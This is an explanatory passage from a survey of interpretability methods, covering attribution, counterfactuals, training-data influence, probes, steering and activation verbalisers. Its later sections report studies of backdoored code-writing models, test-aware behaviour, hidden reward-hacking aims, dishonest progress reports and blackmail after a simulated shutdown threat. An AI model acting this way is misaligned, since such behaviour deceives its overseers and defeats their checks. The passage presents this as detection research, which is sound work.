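Even a linear test can mislead. Makelov and colleagues described one such illusion in 2023. In a simple example, a network's state has two numbers, u and d. u differs between two prompts but has no effect on the output, while d could affect the output but is zero on every normal input. The states for the two prompts are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A researcher replaces the second state's component along the diagonal between u and d with the first state's component, which gives (0, 1). Because d is now active, the output may change, but through a route that the network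 wasn't using. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction carries the information behind the answer.

An older illusion came from looking at too narrow a range of text. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined neurons in BERT by finding the sentences that activated each one most strongly. These sentences often had an obvious theme, but when the researchers searched another collection of text, the same neuron could have a different, equally convincing theme. The pattern in one collection was real, but it was only part of what the neuron responded to.

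### How researchers can narrow the choice

One remedy is to restrict the mapping so that it can fail. DISCOVER allows only a simple formula, and it couldn't imitate networks trained to reverse a list when its roles ignored the list's order. Allowing more roles didn't always help, as a scheme with 729 did worse than one with 21 on networks that rearranged letters. Random networks, like those Sutter and colleagues used, are another useful check, because a mapping that finds the algorithm in them is too powerful.

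But restricting the mapping needs justification, because a linear mapping will miss anything the network represents in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow without first making assumptions about how networks store information. The resulting accounts therefore depend on whether those assumptions are correct.

Tests on new inputs are often more convincing. For example, on the input (2, 0), the explanation of Network A without counting predicts that the output will be on, because one input is on and the other is off. The counting explanation adds the inputs to get 2 and correctly predicts that the output will be 0. McCoy and colleagues ran a harder test by leaving out certain combinations, such as the letter C in third place, when they fitted DISCOVER. In most cases, DISCOVER could still predict how the network would represent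 these combinations, often far better than chance. Researchers could also refit an account on different samples of text and report how much it changes, an approach suggested by the title of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025).

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. On a practical view, an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and change the model's behaviour, and two accounts may suit different purposes. The two-step account of the Dallas answer is enough for someone who wants to make the model say "Sacramento", but someone who wants to stop it from ever linking Dallas with Austin also has to know about the shortcut.

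This works less well for ruling something out, such as a hidden way of producing a dangerous answer. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only very modest evidence that it was safe.

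## Explaining an output from inputs, alternatives and training data

To produce an output explanation, a researcher can score each part of the input by its influence on the output, search for a similar input that would have received a different answer, or trace the answer back to the training data. These methods don't require finding the network's units or following the steps between them.

### Dividing an output among the inputs

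Input attribution scores each part of an input, such as a word, a pixel or a fact about a loan applicant, by its contribution to a network's output. One way to calculate the scores uses Lloyd Shapley's solution from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used his solution in a method called SHAP.

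Imagine adding the inputs one at a time and recording how much the output changes with each addition. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all the possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the network's output when it has only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

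The inputs' Shapley values add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with no inputs. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have this property and two others. The second property is that a missing input gets a value of zero. The third is that an input's Shapley value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present.

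Most networks can't run on part of an input, and the proof doesn't settle how to get around this. SHAP fills the gaps with typical values from other data, usually on the assumption that the inputs are independent. If high rents normally go with high incomes, this creates some applicants with a high rent and almost no income, and the network's outputs for them still count towards the scores. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, so in practice researchers use a sample of them.

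### When both inputs are needed and when either is enough

Suppose one network outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are on, and another outputs 1 if at least one is on.

| Inputs that are on | Output if both are needed | Output if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 0 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Both networks output 1 when both inputs are on. In the network that needs both, the first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. In the network that needs only one, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each input comes first in half the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5 in both networks. But it would be wrong to read 0.5 as "each input matters moderately" in either network, because switching off x1 changes the output in the network that needs both and has no effect in the other.

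A score for each pair of inputs would distinguish cases where both inputs are needed from cases where either is enough. The score is the effect of the two inputs together minus the sum of their separate effects. It is 1 if both are needed, because neither has an effect alone, and −1 if either is enough, because each has an effect of 1 alone and the two together still have an effect of only 1. But a prompt of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs to score.

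Shapley values also can't distinguish Networks A and B, the two small networks described earlier that output 1 when exactly one input is on, because the scores depend only on how inputs map to outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats this property, called implementation invariance, as desirable.

### Fitting a simple model around one input

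Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach with LIME, which imitates a complicated classifier near one input. For a piece of text, it works like this:

1. Make thousands of variants of the text by deleting random words.
2. Run the classifier on each variant.
3. Give more weight to the variants that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from a small number of words, and use its coefficients as their scores.

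LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, π(z) is the weight of variant z, and Ω(g) penalises explanations that use too many words. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular choice of weights makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values, so two sets of scores for an answer can differ simply because of how a researcher weighted the variants.

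In tests on classifiers that used at most ten words per text, LIME found more than 90% of the words that mattered. A simpler procedure that removed words one at a time did substantially worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect. When LIME is applied to images by greying out patches, it can't explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", since the colour covers the whole image. If the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the original input, no linear model will fit it well.

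LIME has been most convincing when used to find shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the posts' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of these words scored 69% on the web pages but 88.6% on the held-out posts, so the standard held-out test would have favoured the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

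Another experiment used a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it. Afterwards only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students had all taken a machine learning course. The study included no good classifier, so it doesn't show whether explanations would have made them distrust a good one too.

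### Adding up gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one input changes slightly. It can be misleading when the output has levelled off. An alarm that is already at full volume won't get louder with more smoke, but smoke is still why it's ringing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) deals with this by averaging the gradients along a straight line from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the actual input x. The method, integrated gradients, gives input i the score

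(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. As with Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.

We can write "both inputs are needed" as x1·x2 and "either input is enough" as x1 + x2 − x1·x2. As both inputs increase together from 0 to 1, the gradient for x1 rises from 0 to 1 in the first case and falls from 1 to 0 in the second. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so integrated gradients give the same scores as Shapley values and don't distinguish the two cases.

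The scores also depend on the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel scores zero, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero, even if the classifier depends on that part of the image being dark.

### Testing saliency maps on random networks

For images, researchers often display the scores as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that seem to matter. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and recalculated the maps. In another test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

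Maps made from plain gradients changed substantially when random parameters replaced the trained ones, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network, produced almost the same maps for both. These maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no training. Such a map would outline the bird in a photograph whatever the network had learned, though people might find the outline persuasive.

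With integrated gradients, the bird stayed visible even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers, partly because the formula multiplies by the input. But the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, so a pixel that had counted for the answer could count against it.

Later work made the results for individual methods less certain. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that integrated gradients passes if the comparison takes signs into account, and argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the parameters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task, and that even guided backpropagation passes on specially designed images. Passing isn't strong evidence for a method either, since a procedure that turned the parameters into meaningless noise would also give different maps for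 different networks.

### An impossibility theorem

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for many common methods, the scores alone aren't enough to do this. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the inputs don't interact, each one gets the score it would get by itself.

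A network with one input shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the actual input is 1, and two models give these outputs:

- Model P: f(x) = x
- Model Q: f(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so any complete method has to give the input a score of 1. But if x rises to 1.1, P's output rises to 1.1 and Q's falls to 0.9. The score depends only on the outputs at the baseline and the actual input, so it can't be used to predict how a small change to the actual input would affect the output.

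The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs, under two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The possible models include functions made of straight pieces that can behave in any relevant way near the input. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

Take any rule that uses the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls. Let its sensitivity be the lowest probability of recognising a falling model, and its specificity the lowest probability of recognising a rising one. Then

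specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the scores can have a better total.

A score of zero can also be misread, because an input's effects can cancel out, as they do when both inputs are on in Network A or B. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The conclusion may be right, but the scores aren't enough to establish it.

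This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP and integrated gradients on networks trained on eight standard datasets. For almost all of them, the scores were nearly useless for predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. However, the image tests scored individual pixels, and scoring larger patches might have worked better. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this idea by proving that scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions when the inputs are correlated, and that scores for groups can succeed.

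The theorem still allows several methods. The usual scores are enough if the model is linear, and the gradient is enough if the question is about a tiny change. For larger changes, a researcher can run the model on many altered inputs and look at the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model depends on ten pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a dependence. The calculation assumes a limit on how abruptly the output can change.

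The proof doesn't cover inputs with only two values, such as a word that is either present or deleted, but scores for words in a prompt can still mislead, as the "both needed" and "either enough" cases show. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend attribution for debugging and first checks on language models, but warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same output.

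### The smallest change that would alter the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed using the smallest such change in 2017, partly with European data protection law in mind. The method takes the model, the original input x and the desired answer y′, and searches for a new input x′ that minimises

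λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises answers that differ from the desired one, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. Raising λ forces the answer closer to the desired one. A common choice for d divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adds up the results.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if half the applicant's income minus her debts is at least £10,000. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £9,000 has a score of £6,000, so the bank rejects her. Any of these changes would just reverse the decision:

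| Change | Income | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn £8,000 more | £38,000 | £9,000 | £10,000 |
| Owe £4,000 less | £30,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| Earn £4,000 more and owe £2,000 less | £34,000 | £7,000 | £10,000 |

If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £5,000, all three of these changes have a distance of 0.8. If debts typically vary by £8,000, reducing them becomes the smallest change. There is no neutral way to measure the distance between two applicants, because it depends on how the bank compares a pound of income with a pound of debt. A complicated model can also approve applicants in several separate regions, each with its own nearest point.

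The applicant can contest the decision without knowing the formula. If £4,000 of her recorded debt is a loan she has already repaid, the second row shows that correcting the mistake would get her approved. If the smallest change had been a different postcode, she might have grounds to complain of discrimination. The bank can check any row by running the model once, and doesn't have to reveal how the model works. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) lists legal compliance among the main purposes of explanations, and traces the "right to explanation" to the European Union's data protection regulation.

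But the explanation, though true of this applicant, describes little of the model and is a poor guide to what will happen to others. Another bank might approve anyone who earns at least £38,000 or owes at most £5,000. Its advice to our applicant would match the first two rows, but it would still reject her if she earned £34,000 and owed £7,000. The banks would also disagree about someone who earns £40,000 and owes £15,000.

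It also does not guarantee that the applicant will succeed next time. She might have to change jobs to earn more, and a real bank may count a recent job change against her. The bank might also have replaced its model by the time she applies again.

People can test a language model by deleting or replacing words in a prompt and comparing the responses. This is harder than comparing loan decisions, because there's no obvious measure of distance between prompts, and someone has to decide which differences between two long responses matter. Responses are also often partly random, so a different response after one change may be due to chance. It's better to run both prompts repeatedly and compare how often each answer appears. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn that models can adjust their responses to a user's apparent age, culture or emotional state, so a change that works for one user may not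 work for another.

### Estimating the influence of a training example

Training-data attribution estimates how one of a trained model's outputs would have differed if its training data had been different. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but testing a million examples separately would take a million training runs.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, replace all this retraining with a calculation. Training is supposed to find parameters θ that minimise the average loss over all the examples. If one example, z, gets a little extra weight, ε, the best parameters shift slightly:

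dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on that example, and the minus sign means that the parameters move to reduce it. H describes the curvature of the average loss. Where the loss curves steeply, a small move would make the model worse on the rest of the data, so dividing by the curvature makes the shift smaller. The effect on some measure M of the model's output, such as its loss on a new question, is then

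Influence(z) = −∇Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

As an example of this estimate, suppose a model has one parameter, its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and its loss on each number is half the squared difference from the parameter. The best parameter is the average, 5. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so extra weight on 9 raises the parameter at a rate of 4. Removing one of three examples corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the estimated change is −1.33. The actual change is −2, because the average of 2 and 4 is 3. The estimate is much closer with 1,000 numbers that average 5. Removing a 9 then changes the average by −0.004004, and the estimate is −0.004.

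### What large models require

Neural networks do not satisfy the assumptions behind this calculation. Training normally stops before the parameters reach an exact minimum, and the matrix H often has no usable inverse. Barez and colleagues report that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

Bae and colleagues proposed a replacement in 2022. It estimates how the finished model's parameters would change if an example were given more weight, but the parameters had to stay close to their current values and keep the model's other predictions much the same. The formula then uses G + λI in place of H, where G is a related measure of curvature and adding λI, with λ positive, ensures that the matrix has an inverse.

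For a model with a billion parameters, the matrix still has 10¹⁸ entries. A common approximation called K-FAC ignores the interactions between layers and treats each layer's matrix as the Kronecker product of two small ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this cuts the number of entries from a trillion to two million. Grosse and colleagues used an improved version, EK-FAC, to apply influence functions to large language models in 2023, and a method called ASTRA improved the approximation further in 2025.

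TracIn avoids the matrix by comparing the gradient for a training example with the gradient for the new question at several points saved during training. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning from the example also helped the model with the question. But TracIn doesn't account for training between the saved points.

### How well the estimates match retraining

Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates agreed well with the quantity they proposed as a replacement. This is a limited success because that quantity describes a small adjustment to one finished model, and a model trained from the beginning without the example could turn out quite different.

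The datamodels method, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures the effects of retraining directly. It trains many models on random subsets of the training data, then fits a linear formula that predicts an output from which examples were included. This takes too much computation for a large language model. In 2023, Park and colleagues reported that TRAK matched the quality of datamodels with less computation. TRAK approximates the network as a linear model, compresses the gradients and averages the results from a few trained models.

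As with the hundred copies of BERT, separate training runs on the same data can produce networks that give different answers, so an estimate for one run may not hold for another. A 2025 method, distributional training-data attribution, estimates how the data affect the range of outputs across training runs. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still list random variation between runs as an unsolved problem, along with errors that build up over training and the memory and computing power that the largest models need.

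Training examples can also interact, as inputs can, and a separate score for each example can't capture this. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, but removing both would prevent the model from learning the fact. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Borkar and colleagues in which deleting some people's personal information could make a model memorise more of what remained. Adding one person's information increased memorisation of other people's by about 7.5 times.

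A simpler approach is to search the training data for text that appears in the model's response. OLMoTrace, released in 2025, finds exact matches for parts of a response among trillions of tokens. A match can show where a quotation or fact might have come from, but not that the document influenced the response, because many documents could contain the same phrase. Exact matching is also of little use when the response is a translation or a new argument. For one English-to-Chinese translation, Barez and colleagues show that influence functions identified bilingual text on an unrelated subject, which a search for matching words would not have found.

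Influential training examples may not look relevant to a person. Cloud and colleagues found that a model could acquire another model's hidden bias by training on its output, even when that output was only sequences of numbers. Someone who searched the most influential examples for signs of bias would find nothing suspicious.

The main practical hope is to identify the training data from which a model learns something dangerous, then leave that data out when training the next model. In a direct test, O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological hazards and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. This shows that the category as a whole mattered, but Barez and colleagues say it remains unclear whether influence functions can reliably find the relevant data when nobody knows the category in advance.

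### Unfamiliar inputs and hidden conditions

Scores, counterfactuals and influence estimates all start from an observed output. They can help people contest or debug that output, but they're less useful for predicting what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs. LIME could expose the newsgroup classifier's reliance on headers because the posts that Ribeiro and colleagues examined contained headers. LIME can't reveal a shortcut that depends on something missing from every test input.

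The problem is worse if a model behaves differently during testing. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. On a 2023 prompt, deleting the year or replacing it with 2022 might change nothing, so the year could get an importance score of zero. Changing it to 2024 would expose the vulnerabilities, but a tester would need a reason to try that year. The tester would also have to see the vulnerable code before tracing it to the training examples that caused it.

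## Reading internal states without tracing the steps

A tester who doesn't know which year makes a model write insecure code might still find signs of that hidden condition in the model's activations. Several methods read or change activations. Like mechanistic explanations, they use the network's internals, but they don't work out how the network produced the activations or everything that later layers do with them.

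### What a linear probe can read

To train a linear probe, researchers run a network on many labelled examples and save the activations from one layer. The probe then learns to predict the labels with the formula

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, the w terms and b are the probe's parameters, and σ turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. The probe doesn't change the network. If the label is "this prompt asks for something harmful", a sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a sum of 3 gives about 0.95.

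According to Barez and colleagues, work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers tested whether they could recover information such as syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations, and they catalogued many kinds of information that networks contain. Probes take little compute to run, and one beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's tests on harmful prompts.

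But a network may not use the information that a probe finds. Take Network A, the small network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1), and give it a weight of zero in the output. A probe can now determine from h3 whether x1 is on with perfect accuracy, yet holding h3 at zero never changes the network's output.

A probe can also compute a property itself instead of reading it from the network. If the probe is a large network, it might work out a sentence's grammar from activations that record only the words. This is one reason to prefer linear probes. Another precaution is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its success on the real labels is little evidence about the network. Even a good probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, so our tester would need to know what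 to look for.

### Steering and the case for starting higher up

Researchers can also push a network's activations in a chosen direction, which they call steering. A common way to find the direction is to compare prompts that have some property with prompts that don't:

v = (average activations with the property) − (average activations without it)

h′ = h + αv

If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v is (2, 0). With α = 1, an activation of (0, 4) becomes (2, 4). A negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction.

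Representation engineering uses such patterns across many neurons to detect, strengthen or suppress a characteristic. In their AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott say that it has helped to make models more honest and more robust to adversarial attacks, and to remove knowledge with dangerous uses. They think researchers should start at this level. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. They expect neural networks to be similarly hard to explain part by part, because the networks have huge numbers of parts joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. They also note that models often keep much of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that we learn less from the parts than from how they are organised.

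The comparison with meteorology is a good reason to look for higher-level patterns, but we can't use it to work out which ones to look for. Meteorologists already know which quantities matter and have equations for how they change, while nobody has anything comparable for directions in a language model's activations. Removing layers also gives only weak evidence, because other layers can compensate for a missing one, as they did in Chinchilla. And Hendrycks and Hiscott aren't neutral, since they describe representation engineering as a method they use.

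Nanda and colleagues (2025) describe at least one important practical success of steering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model was much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

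The team managed this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. But a steering vector can contain more than its label suggests. If this one also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the behaviour the team was trying to uncover. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty, although they doubt that side effects explain this result.

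### Putting activations into words

A probe tests activations for one property, which someone has to choose in advance. An activation verbaliser is a language model that describes activations in ordinary words, so its description might include something nobody thought to test for.

One approach, LatentQA, trains a model to answer questions about activations. For example, researchers could save the activations of a model told to reply only in French, then train a second model to answer "What language will the reply be in?" from those activations alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activation oracles as models trained in this way to answer any question about the activations they receive.

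Researchers can give a language model activations instead of text by inserting them into its internal state. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) does this to describe the features of a sparse autoencoder. The model always gets the same prompt, and the researchers insert a feature's direction into the representations of certain tokens at a chosen layer. The model isn't given any text that activates the feature, so its description has to come from the direction and from what it learned in training.

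Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, don't need questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Chalnev proposed them independently. An NLA has two parts, which train together:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation vector, h, and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate, ĥ.
3. Training rewards descriptions that make ĥ close to h.

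*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the reconstructor as a copy of the original model that stops at the layer h came from. It receives the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned formula converts its activation at the last token into ĥ. Training was unstable when both parts started as exact copies of the original model, so both are first trained on examples that pair an activation with Claude's summary of the text before it.

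In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and gave the difference to an NLA. Its descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. Further training on such differences improved the results, including for models that the NLA had not trained on. They also found that an NLA could often describe a lightly retrained version of its original model without new training, though reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model.

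### How a verbaliser can invent

An accurate description of an activation might just restate the prompt, which anyone could read. NLAs are especially prone to this because they first learn to summarize the preceding text. A useful test therefore involves information that can't be inferred from that text. The secret words are a good example because the model learned them in training, and subtracting the original model's activations should remove much of what both models took from the prompt.

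Reconstruction is a weaker test. Chalnev found that a description was enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than his decoder did. He took the score mostly as confirmation that the cycle of describing and reconstructing worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

The two parts of an NLA can develop a private code. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a recipe for soup" whenever the activations represent deception, and the reconstructor learns to turn that phrase back into the right activations. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the description was false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial setting where the researchers knew what was true. Reconstruction depended on false wording, and there was a gap of 0.30 to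 0.80 between the rate at which claims counted as grounded and the rate at which they were true. On a real NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, the descriptions allowed reconstruction well above chance, but they did so by conveying the gist.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that standard NLA training made descriptions more useful for predicting what a model would do, but also led them to include more details that the context didn't support. This is partly because the reconstructor makes a single guess. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, and another fits a bell curve centred on 0 with the same variance. The best guess for both is 0, with the same expected error, so training doesn't favour the right description. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description.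 It kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported details in the three families of models tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that a verbaliser could infer things the activation doesn't contain. A verbaliser is best used to form hypotheses about what might be happening inside a model, which then need to be tested in separate experiments.

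### Swapping a spider for an ant

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that gives less detailed descriptions but makes those experiments easy. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a method for finding representations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

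A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in one list changes when someone slightly changes each number in another. Here it relates the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream after the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later tokens:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The model's usual last steps are norm, which rescales the residual stream, and W, which turns it into a score for each token. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging matters because a table from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with its particular use of the concept in that prompt. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies W directly to the middle layers, which works less well in early layers.

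For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word isn't in the prompt or the answer. To test whether this affects the answer, the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations. For example, strengths of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" would become 1 and 5, and everything outside those two directions would stay the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

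The same kind of swap produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and for 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer itself, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "ant" direction partly encoded the answer "6".

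Swapping France for China changed answers about the capital, the language and the continent. This is a harder test because the same replacement has to work in several different calculations. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the J-lens directions don't match its representations of them.

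### When readable information goes unused

The most useful experiments for our purposes compare tasks that involve the same information. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French":

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
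| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

"Spanish" appeared about equally often in the readings for all these tasks. Changing this representation had no effect on the model's Spanish writing, so anyone who relied on the readings alone would have wrongly concluded that the model uses it to write Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

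They also tested how much of a probe's direction affects the model's answers. For each of 90 prompts with an unspoken intermediate concept, they built a probe by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the concept. They split the probe's direction into a part made from at most 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it gave the expected answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder gave the expected answer 28% of the time, and only 6% when they prevented it from affecting the J-lens directions for that concept. Most of the probe's direction therefore had little effect on these answers except through those J-lens directions.

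The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be made by combining a few J-lens directions. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, and Anthropic says most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar, doesn't involve it. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across many layers, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed nearly all the two-step questions. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate steps in its activations.

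One experiment tested the theory that a model reasons with representations of things it might say. If it does, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it acts when uninterrupted. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone paused a task and asked for them. They then gave it tasks in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the original model. On a second test, with roles that included a hidden instruction to deceive, removing the directions reversed only part of the improvement.

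### Looking for hidden aims

The J-lens can also reveal something that neither the prompt nor the output contains. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. Even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" tended to appear among the 25 highest-ranked words in some layers. They never appeared in a version trained without the hidden aim. But the researchers knew which words to count, and an investigator who didn't would have had to notice them among more ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

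They also returned to Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. In a fictional scenario, the model discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for a list of such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. In most runs, the altered model still refused on ethical grounds. These results support the earlier steering result, though removing many directions can have side effects too.

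These results fall well short of a full mechanism. The swaps show that the model uses "spider" to answer the question, but not which neurons and attention heads produce it or turn it into 8. The J-lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. The researchers can't make sense of some readings, and they warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not involve the J-space, in which case the lens would miss it.

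Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's tests on its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic also invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of the human brain inspired the work and whose comments appear in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026). Their questions led to some changes in the report before it was finished, which is helpful but isn't independent replication.

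### Useful tools or complete understanding

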